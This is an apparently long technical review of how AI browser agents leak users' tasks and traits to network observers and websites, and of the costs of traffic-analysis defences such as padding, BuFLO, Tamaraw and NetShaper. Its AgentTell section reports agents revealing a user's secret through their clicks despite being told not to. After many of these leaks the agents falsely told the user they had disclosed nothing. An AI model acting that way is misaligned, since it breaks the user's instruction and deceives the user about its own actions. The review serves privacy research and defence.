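An agent connects to each website it reads, and the list of sites can reveal a lot about its task. Running the browser on the agent provider's servers instead of the user's machine hides that list from the user's internet provider, but the agent provider can still see all of it, and each website can still see the agent's visit to it. Researchers have measured how much such a list reveals and what an agent's clicks reveal to websites, but they have not compared the same tasks with the browser running in each place.

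### Local and cloud products

The browser and the model can each run locally or on remote servers, as Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) note in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*. Of the eight products they examined, ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase's Director ran the browser in the cloud. Perplexity's Comet and Amazon's Nova Act ran it on the user's machine, and Browser Use, an open-source agent, could do either.

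Even when the browser runs on the user's machine, it sends the model a description of the current page at each step. If the model runs remotely, that description goes to the company that hosts it. The pages stay on the user's machine only if the model runs there too.

Where the browser runs also affects what a compromised agent could reach. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), an agent running as a browser extension can use sites where the user is already logged in, while one in an isolated remote browser starts without the user's stored passwords or files.

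### Recovering a question from a list of websites

Jeong and colleagues studied research agents that browse from the user's machine. Their observer is an internet provider, employer or other network operator who sees the names of the websites the agent visits, the order of the visits, and the time and size of the traffic. The observer can't see which pages the agent opens on a site or what it searches for there. When the agent delegates a search to the model's provider, the observer sees no additional website names.

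Jeong and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack uses only IP addresses and timing, but in their experiments the observer used domain names, and adding timing did not consistently improve the results. They assumed that the user had no VPN and that neither DNS lookups nor TLS connections hid the names. If the names were hidden, the observer would still see the IP addresses, which *Domain Name Encryption Is Not Enough* (2021) treats as a way to identify websites. Jeong and colleagues did not test how well IP addresses alone would reveal a question.

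Researchers took 163 research questions from public collections for testing search systems and gave them to GPT Researcher, an open-source agent. It visited between 65 and 78 domains per question on average, depending on the collection. They then showed a language model a few lists of domains, each with the question that produced it, and asked it to guess the question for a new list. One of the example lists came from a question about traditional Swahili dishes and included africageographic.com and a travel site.

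The abstract gives 70 to 140 domains per request. The upper figure seems to come from a separate test with another agent, AutoGen, which averaged 144 domains and 174 page addresses. These averages may cover a simulated user's week, since a week's 21 to 35 requests, at a minimum of five pages each, would total 105 to 175 pages.

### What "73%" measures

A guess can be revealing even if its wording is wrong. If a user asks an agent to compare visas for remote workers in Italy and Spain, an observer who guesses "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" has learned most of what matters. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed their own measure, OBELS, in which a language model breaks both questions into goals, types of source and subjects. It then scores how well they match, from 0 to 1, on four points:

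- whether the goal is the same, such as comparing or planning (0.770 on average)
- whether the questions call for the same type of source, such as travel agencies or health databases (0.735)
- whether the subjects have similar meanings (0.520)
- whether any difference in detail, such as "Italy" instead of "Rome and Venice", is minor (0.640)

The claim that the attack recovers "over 73%" of a prompt's functional and domain knowledge refers to the first two scores, not to the share of questions recovered. When a language model judged whether the guess would lead an agent to do essentially the same task, the average score was only 0.415.

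The headline scores also come from one of the more favourable tests, which used 20 questions from one collection. The first two scores fell to 0.585 and 0.615 on another collection, and were 0.565 and 0.625 when AutoGen answered the original 20 questions. GPT Researcher's higher scores may partly reflect cleaner data, because its recordings came from its own log of visited pages, while AutoGen's included the advertising and tracking traffic that a real observer would also capture.

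Running the model locally did little to reduce the leak. With open models in place of GPT-4, GPT Researcher's scores on the original collection were 0.735 and 0.745. The website visits alone gave the internet provider enough information, so it didn't need to see the model's traffic.

### Seeing only part of the list

An observer may miss some visits, for example because many websites share a hosting company's servers. Jeong and colleagues simulated this by removing domains from the list. They also had a language model rate the agent's reports at each level to see how many of the sites a good report needed.

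| Share of domains visible | Same goal | Same type of source | Similar subject | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 8.55 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.515 | 8.50 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.475 | 8.60 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 | 8.54 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.455 | 0.335 | 8.32 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 | 7.65 |

Hiding 60% of the domains gave little protection, because a research agent visits many sites on the same subject. The scale is also lenient. In the last row, the observer sees only 2% of about 70 domains, or one or two names, yet the guesses still score between 0.275 and 0.410.

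The report ratings suggest that visiting fewer sites could be an easy defence. An agent that visited a tenth as many might write equally useful reports and reveal noticeably less. The researchers also recommend using general sources such as Wikipedia, or the model's own knowledge, where these are good enough. That would work for a question about depression, but not for the box buyer's agent, which needs a supplier's current prices.

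### Decoy questions

The other defence ran decoy research tasks alongside the real one, so that the observer saw a mixture of websites. One decoy lowered the score for the goal from 0.770 to 0.610, and five lowered it to 0.565. With five decoys, the paper's six measures fell by between 20% and 58%, and their average fall matches the 29% reduction given in the abstract.

Using five decoys means running six research tasks to answer one question, and Jeong and colleagues measured only part of the added cost and delay. The score rose to 0.650 with five decoys, even though shuffling the real and invented visits together should have made the observer's job harder. The rise could be due to chance, since there were only 20 test questions. An observer who knew about the decoys might also sort the sites by subject and guess several questions, one of which would be real.

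### Personal traits over a week

An observer can learn more about a user from repeated use. AgentPrint inferred occupations from the agents people choose, while Jeong and colleagues used the websites that an agent visits to infer 32 traits, including age, religion, income and political views. They tested this on 35 synthetic people. For each person, a language model wrote requests for seven sessions, designed to hint at five chosen traits.

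The "up to 19 of 32" figure is the highest for any one person and counts traits with a similarity score above 0.7. Most people had 12 to 14 such traits after seven sessions, and 6 to 10 after three. Traits outside the chosen five often scored above 0.5, so the deliberate hints do not explain the whole result.

Some of the highest scores were for traits that are easy to guess. Health insurance scored 0.98, veteran status 0.90 and household language 0.86, but most American adults have insurance, are not veterans and speak English at home. The paper doesn't report a score for always guessing the most common answer, so it's unclear how much the traffic added.

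Decoy requests, written for an invented person with conflicting traits, lowered the median score for occupational traits by 24%, but for demographic traits by only 8%. Scores for behavioural traits, such as lifestyle and mannerisms, did not change.

### Browsing style from packet sizes and timing

An observer may be able to infer something about the user without knowing which websites the agent visits. In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) assume a passive network observer who sees only packet sizes, directions and timing. They wrote 15 profiles, such as a price-sensitive shopper, a skeptical fact-checker and an impatient skimmer, and had agents browse ten websites, including Amazon, YouTube and LinkedIn, in the style of each.

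From 1,000 consecutive packets, a classifier picked the right profile about 84% of the time on traffic from all ten sites. It chose among 15 profiles and "none of these", so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The paper also reports about 80% for what appears to be the same test. When the traffic came from a profile outside the 15, the classifier still assigned it to one of them 34.4% of the time.

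Song and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to test the method on real users. Their results show that agents with different instructions leave different traffic, but not that an observer could recognise a fact-checker's own browsing. The differences between agents matter if users give their agents lasting preferences.

It is also uncertain whether the attack would work through a VPN or Tor, although the paper names both as typical settings. The researchers took each sample from a single connection, but a VPN usually combines a user's connections in one tunnel. The researchers also tested no defences.

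### What a website learns from an agent's choices

A website can observe an agent's clicks wherever the browser runs. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those clicks reveal something the agent learned on an earlier site. The observer operates the second site and reads its ordinary access log, but cannot see the agent's memory or the first site.

In one scenario, the agent looks up the user's role in a trade union's membership list and then registers the user for a community event. The event's website lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or independently. The user has told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website, but agents that had read about the membership registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions.

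Across 20 such scenarios and six models, agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. Control sessions omitted the first website to test whether agents favored certain options regardless of the secret. In these sessions, agents chose the neutral option 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% when they had the secret.

Occupations, subscription levels and account settings leaked most, while the user's bank hardly leaked at all. The choice matching the bank was only 2.6 percentage points more common than in sessions without the secret. The models may be better at identifying a bank's name as private than at identifying that opening "resources for clinicians" reveals a job.

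Telling the agent to protect the secret did not always prevent leaks. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent noted in its memory that it would not share what it had learned, but it still revealed the secret in 56.7% of those sessions. After 34.5% of all leaks, it told the user it had disclosed nothing. Shahriar and colleagues recommend that agents choose the neutral option when it completes the task equally well, and carry less information from one task to the next.

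The websites were simple and synthetic, and each offered a choice for every possible secret. Real sites may not have options that match the secrets so closely, though an operator who wanted the information could add them. In some scenarios, a revealing choice, such as a page of resources for the user's profession, might also be more useful to the user.

*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on real shopping sites. Agents attempted 180 tasks on Amazon and eBay, with irrelevant personal details mixed into the requests. Over 1,080 runs, they disclosed these details about five times as often through clicks, scrolling and navigation as through typed text. Removing the details beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9%. However, the language model that counted the disclosures had a list of the details to look for, so a shop without that list might not notice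 all of them.

### Does moving the browser to the cloud help?

The table separates what each observer can see from how well researchers have tested it.

| Observer | Browser on the user's machine | Browser in the cloud | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's internet provider | Websites, sizes and timing | Only traffic to the agent service | Measured for local browsing; the loss of the website list follows from the architecture |
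| Agent provider | Whatever the browser sends to its model | All visits and pages | Follows from the architecture |
| Network near the provider's servers | No website visits | Visits by many customers, mixed together | Follows from the architecture |
| Website | Agent's actions and the user's network address | Agent's actions and the provider's network address | Actions measured; addresses follow from the architecture |

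Only one small test has examined what the list of websites a cloud agent visits reveals. Jeong and colleagues ran five questions through OpenAI's Deep Research, which browses from OpenAI's servers, and gave the resulting websites to their language model. Its guesses scored 0.680 for the goal and 0.720 for the type of source, close to the results for local agents. The user's internet provider would not have seen those websites. The test suggests that the list is about as revealing as a local agent's to anyone who does see it, though five questions are too few to be sure.

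The connection to the cloud service has its own side channels, which AgentPrint used to recognise agents. If a service also shows the user live pictures of the remote browser, the sizes of those pictures might reveal something about the pages, but none of these studies tested that.

Websites can recognise both kinds of agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents, two of them in the cloud, with 56 students on a test website. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another almost perfectly. Most local agents reported the screen size and other details of the machine they ran on. A cloud browser hides the user's machine, but its own details can identify the service. For example, Manus nearly always appeared as a Linux computer with six processor cores. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) identified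 six agents without error by also using details of the network connection. Both studies used fixed lists of agents, so their accuracy would probably be lower on the open web.

A cloud browser would hide the names of the box buyer's suppliers from a café's Wi-Fi operator, but it would give the agent provider a complete record of the visits, which the provider might not get if the browser and model both ran locally. A VPN would also hide the suppliers from the café, though Jeong and colleagues count VPN companies among the possible observers.

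## What padding, batching and constant-rate sending can achieve, and their cost

A defence against traffic analysis can change the number of messages, their timing and their apparent size. Each change adds data, delay or both. Researchers have measured this overhead mostly on web browsing over Tor, so some of the figures for agents have to be calculated.

### One agent run under different defences

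Suppose the box buyer's agent sends three messages totalling 2,400 bytes: a 300-byte plan at the start, a 1,400-byte price list after two seconds and a 700-byte answer after five. The table shows what an observer on the buyer's connection would record. It leaves out the buyer's own messages and the fixed overhead of each packet.

| Defence | What the observer records | Extra data | Longest delay |
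|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300, 1,400 and 700 bytes at 0, 2 and 5 s | 0% | 0 s |
| Random padding, up to 400 bytes per message | 420, 1,710 and 750 bytes at the same times | 20% | 0 s |
| Sizes rounded up to multiples of 500 bytes | 500, 1,500 and 1,000 bytes at the same times | 25% | 0 s |
| Every message padded to 1,500 bytes | Three equal messages at the same times | 88% | 0 s |
| Batching until the answer is ready | 2,400 bytes at 5 s | 0% | 5 s |
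| Constant rate until the answer has arrived | 12 packets of 500 bytes, half a second apart | 150% | 1 s |
| Constant rate for at least 10 seconds | 20 packets of 500 bytes, half a second apart | 317% | 1 s |

After random padding, the second message is still clearly the largest. Rounding hides smaller differences, because any price list between 1,001 and 1,500 bytes looks the same. Even if all messages are the same size, an observer can still see how many there are and the three-second wait before the answer. Even without size information, a classifier in the tests on agent teams recognised the task more than half the time.

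Batching adds no data and doesn't delay the final answer, but the buyer sees nothing for five seconds. The observer still learns the total size and the finishing time. Padding the batch to 3,000 bytes would obscure the total but add 25% more data. The agent can't put output from before and after a question to the buyer in the same batch, because it has to send the question before it can continue.

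Constant-rate sending hides the sizes and the pauses. The price list takes up three packets and arrives a second late, and the answer arrives half a second late. The observer learns only the time at which the stream stops, and the 10-second minimum hides that too for shorter runs. Halving the rate would cut the extra data from 150% to 46% but double the delays.

### Why random padding weakens with repetition

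Suppose the buyer repeats the request every morning, and the observer wants to know whether the price list is 1,400 or 1,450 bytes long. With one recording, even an ideal observer would be right only 56% of the time. But the padding averages 200 bytes, so the average size over 100 mornings is typically within about 12 bytes of 1,600 for the shorter list and 1,650 for the longer one. The observer can then tell them apart almost every time.

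Liu and colleagues' paper on inevitable leakage gives the general rule that the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of independent recordings. Real price lists change, which would slow the observer down. Padding can also average out within a single long reply, as McDonald and Bar Or suspected in Whisper Leak.

Rounding avoids this weakness because both price lists become 1,500 bytes every morning, so an observer learns nothing from further recordings. But how well rounding protects depends on where the boundaries fall. Lists of 1,490 and 1,510 bytes would become 1,500 and 2,000 bytes, and an observer could tell them apart from a single recording.

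### BuFLO and Tamaraw

Dyer and colleagues introduced the best-known constant-rate defence, BuFLO, in 2012. According to *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), BuFLO sends packets of a fixed size at a fixed rate for a minimum time, or longer if the page needs it. The last row of the table works this way. Runs that need 26 and 27 packets would send exactly that many, so long runs keep their distinct lengths. *How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017) reports that Dyer and colleagues concluded that total size and duration can still distinguish websites, and that hiding them with BuFLO takes a lot of overhead.

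*A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2014) proposed an improvement called Tamaraw. It uses a separate rate for each direction and rounds the number of packets up to a multiple of a chosen number. If that number is ten, the runs of 26 and 27 packets both become 30.

Cai and colleagues compared BuFLO and Tamaraw against an ideal attacker, who can distinguish two websites unless they produce exactly the same traffic. No real classifier can do better on the same data. With 800 websites and 199% extra data, this attacker identified the site 41.5% of the time under BuFLO but only 3.4% under Tamaraw. A stricter version of Tamaraw lowered this to 0.4% but added 687% extra data.

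They also proved the minimum amount of extra data that any defence needs for a given level of security. From their published ratios, the minimum is about 6% for Tamaraw's 3.4% result and about 100% for the 0.4% result. A defence that adds much less data than Tamaraw may therefore be possible at the first level, but at the second, every defence must at least double the traffic.

Measured costs vary with the settings and the websites:

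- *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015) puts BuFLO's extra data at over 100% and describes pages taking two to three times as long to load under defences of this type.
- In one BuFLO configuration that *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2014) cites, 200% extra data still left a classifier able to identify 24.1% of visits to 128 websites.
- For Tamaraw on the real Tor network, Liu and colleagues cite 135% extra data and 78% more delay, from a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues.
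- Khajavi and Wang (2025), in *Lightening the Load*, found average costs for Tamaraw of 151% to 258% in data and 83% to 207% in loading time. Keeping the added time below 10% required 279% extra data.

Khajavi and Wang try to reduce this overhead with Adaptive Tamaraw, which starts at a conservative sending rate and switches to one with less overhead when a classifier recognises a group of similar traffic patterns. They report reducing combined data and time overhead by up to 99 percentage points and limiting any attacker's accuracy to below 30%, but in different settings. The largest reduction came with groups of at least two patterns, for which the accuracy limit could be as high as about 75%. On websites outside the training data, the defence reduced data overhead by only a few percentage points. A research digest from Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, reports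 a newer attack with over 80% accuracy against Adaptive Tamaraw.

### Why hiding one feature was not enough

Cai and colleagues divide a recording into four features: the packet sizes that occur, how often each occurs, the order of the packets and the time between them. Two different recordings must differ in at least one of these. Most early defences changed only sizes, but packet order contains at least as much information, so attackers could use that instead. Later defences added dummy packets or changed timing, and newer classifiers learned to use the information that remained.

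Khajavi and Wang collected the strongest published result against each defence.

| Defence | What it does | Websites identified |
|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | Adds dummy packets during idle periods | 96.6% |
| FRONT | Adds random dummy packets, mostly near the start | 95.9% |
| Surakav | Imitates realistic traffic patterns | 81.5% |
| RegulaTor | Reshapes the most revealing parts | 67.4% |
| Tamaraw | Fixes sizes and rates, rounds the length | 25.3% |

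A defence can still fail when there is a proven limit on attackers' success. Walkie-Talkie, which makes pairs of websites look alike, has such a limit, but the proof assumes that the defence knows the traffic in advance. The strongest attack on Walkie-Talkie was right 93.9% of the time.

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, offer a way to account for what a defence leaves open. They split the total leak into three parts:

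total leak = sizes + what directions add + what timing adds

Each part includes only information that the earlier parts do not provide. A defence that hides sizes can leave the other two parts intact. In the box buyer's run, padding every message to 1,500 bytes removes the first part but leaves the three-second wait in the third.

They tested the method on Tor traffic from 95 websites. Tor already sends data in fixed-size units, so they measured only coarse summaries of direction and timing. The FRONT defence cut the main direction measure by 63%, from 0.637 to 0.236 bits, but the information added by timing stayed at about 0.02 bits. This is consistent with a defence that changes the pattern of directions but not the timing of real packets.

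However, timing accounts for less than a twentieth of the 0.457 bits that remained. Most of the rest came from directions, the feature FRONT was supposed to hide. The three summaries also capture far less information than the classifier that beat FRONT 95.9% of the time must have used, since identifying one of 95 equally likely websites takes 6.6 bits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries are weak substitutes for the full traffic, and that they have not proved that every single-feature defence must fail. Outside Tor, where agents' message sizes vary, each feature's share could be quite different.

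They also list Tamaraw among the defences that attackers broke by using timing. This conflicts with the 25.3% in the table and with Tamaraw's design, which fixes both timing and sizes.

### NetShaper: a limit on the leak

Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *NetShaper*, accept some leakage and set a limit on it with differential privacy. The idea comes from databases, where random noise keeps a published statistic from revealing whether any one person's record is included. For traffic, the guarantee is:

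P[M(d) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d′) ∈ R] + δ

Here M is the random process that produces the visible traffic, d and d′ are two similar streams of data, and R is any set of possible recordings. ε limits how much more likely a recording can be with one stream than with the other, and δ is a small allowance for failure, one in a million in NetShaper's analysis. If ε is 1, no recording is more than about 2.7 times as likely with one stream as with the other. An observer who initially thought the two streams equally likely could pick the right one at most 73% of the time.

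At regular intervals, NetShaper measures how much data is queued, adds random noise to that number and sends the resulting amount. It adds dummy data if the noise is positive and holds some real data for a later interval if the noise is negative.

The full guarantee covers only pairs of streams that differ by less than a set amount within any time window of a chosen length. Suppose the box buyer's service uses one-second intervals, a five-second window and a limit of 1,000 bytes. Replacing a 1,400-byte price list with a 900-byte one changes one interval by 500 bytes, so the full guarantee applies. If the 1,400-byte list instead arrives a second later, two intervals change by 1,400 bytes each, for a total of 2,800 bytes, so the guarantee is weaker.

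The privacy guarantee also weakens over time, because every interval of traffic reveals a little more. In the video test, ε was 1 for a five-second window but 8.92 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour. At 8.92, a traffic recording could be about 7,500 times as likely with one video as with another. The guarantee would weaken in the same way for an agent that worked for an hour with the same settings.

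In practice, much less noise was enough to defeat the known attacks. Without a defence, the researchers' best classifier identified 40 videos more than 99% of the time, but NetShaper defeated it even with ε at 200. For four measurements, an ε of 1 needed about 18 megabytes of noise each time, while an ε of 200 needed less than 0.3 megabytes. Sabzi and colleagues acknowledge that an ε of 200 offers no meaningful theoretical privacy, so its protection depends on the limits of current classifiers, as that of the defeated website defences did.

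The overhead per user falls when many users share one NetShaper tunnel, since the same noise protects all of them. The NetShaper paper reports overheads a thousand times lower than for constant-rate sending, but the constant rate in that comparison was high enough for 1,000 users at peak load. NetShaper also needs trusted equipment or software at both ends, and it is not designed to hide which application is running.

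### Does "inevitable" mean large?

The theorem in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* has five premises:

1. Encryption and the network distort the traffic by no more than an average amount C.
2. Two activities differ on average by at least Δ in some measurable property, such as total size.
3. A small change in the traffic causes only a small change in that property, by at most a factor L.
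4. The observer's recording preserves at least a share ρ of the difference.
5. The distortion is too small to erase the difference: C is less than Δ / 2L.

The difference starts at Δ, and distortion can reduce it by at most L × C for each activity. What remains is Δ − 2LC, and the observer retains at least the share ρ of it. For two equally likely activities, Liu and colleagues derive a minimum for the best possible classifier:

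accuracy ≥ 1/2 + ρ(Δ − 2LC) / 4

In the paper's example, ρ is 0.8, Δ is 1 and L × C is 0.2, so the best classifier is right at least 62% of the time. If a defence raised L × C to 0.49, the guaranteed accuracy would fall to 50.4%, and at 0.5 the theorem would guarantee nothing better than chance.

"Inevitable" therefore means only that the leak is above zero, and the theorem sets no upper limit on it. An observer can also turn a small leak into a large one by combining sessions. One who is right 62% of the time in each session would be right about 99% of the time by taking the majority verdict of 101 independent sessions. An observer who is right 50.4% of the time would need about 85,000 sessions to reach the same accuracy.

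The fifth premise is the weakest part of the argument. Liu and colleagues reason that a useful system can't add unlimited data and delay, so the distortion must be finite. But the argument holds only if the distortion also stays below a particular threshold, and a service that sends at a constant rate might exceed it. Whether an agent service accepts the extra data and delay is a commercial decision.

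One recommendation is to minimise the leak within fixed limits, for example 10% more data and 50 milliseconds more delay. Those limits would rule out every constant-rate defence described here. They might suit web browsing or chat, but an agent's work has different time and data requirements.

### What changes when the traffic comes from an agent

In Dangol's tests, constant-rate sending between agents used 16 times as much data. These tests are among the few direct measurements, and the rest of this comparison is inferred from the box buyer example.

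Delay should be easier to accept for agents than for chat. Someone reading a streamed reply notices a half-second pause, but a buyer who expects an agent to deliver a comparison in ten minutes probably would not. However, delays add up when the agent must wait for each message before continuing. Half a second on each of 100 sequential tool calls would lengthen the run by 50 seconds.

Constant-rate sending adds more traffic as runs get longer, because the stream continues while the agent waits. If the box buyer's agent waited an hour for a supplier's reply, the stream in the example would carry 3.6 megabytes instead of 2,400 bytes, 1,500 times as much. For one buyer, that is about the size of a photo, but a provider with a million such sessions open at once would have to send a gigabyte every second.

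Large files are a harder problem. At the example's rate of 1,000 bytes a second, a five-megabyte report would take 83 minutes to arrive. A rate high enough to deliver it in five seconds would use 3.6 gigabytes an hour. If the service raised the rate only when it had a file to send, the observer would see the change and learn that a file was on its way.
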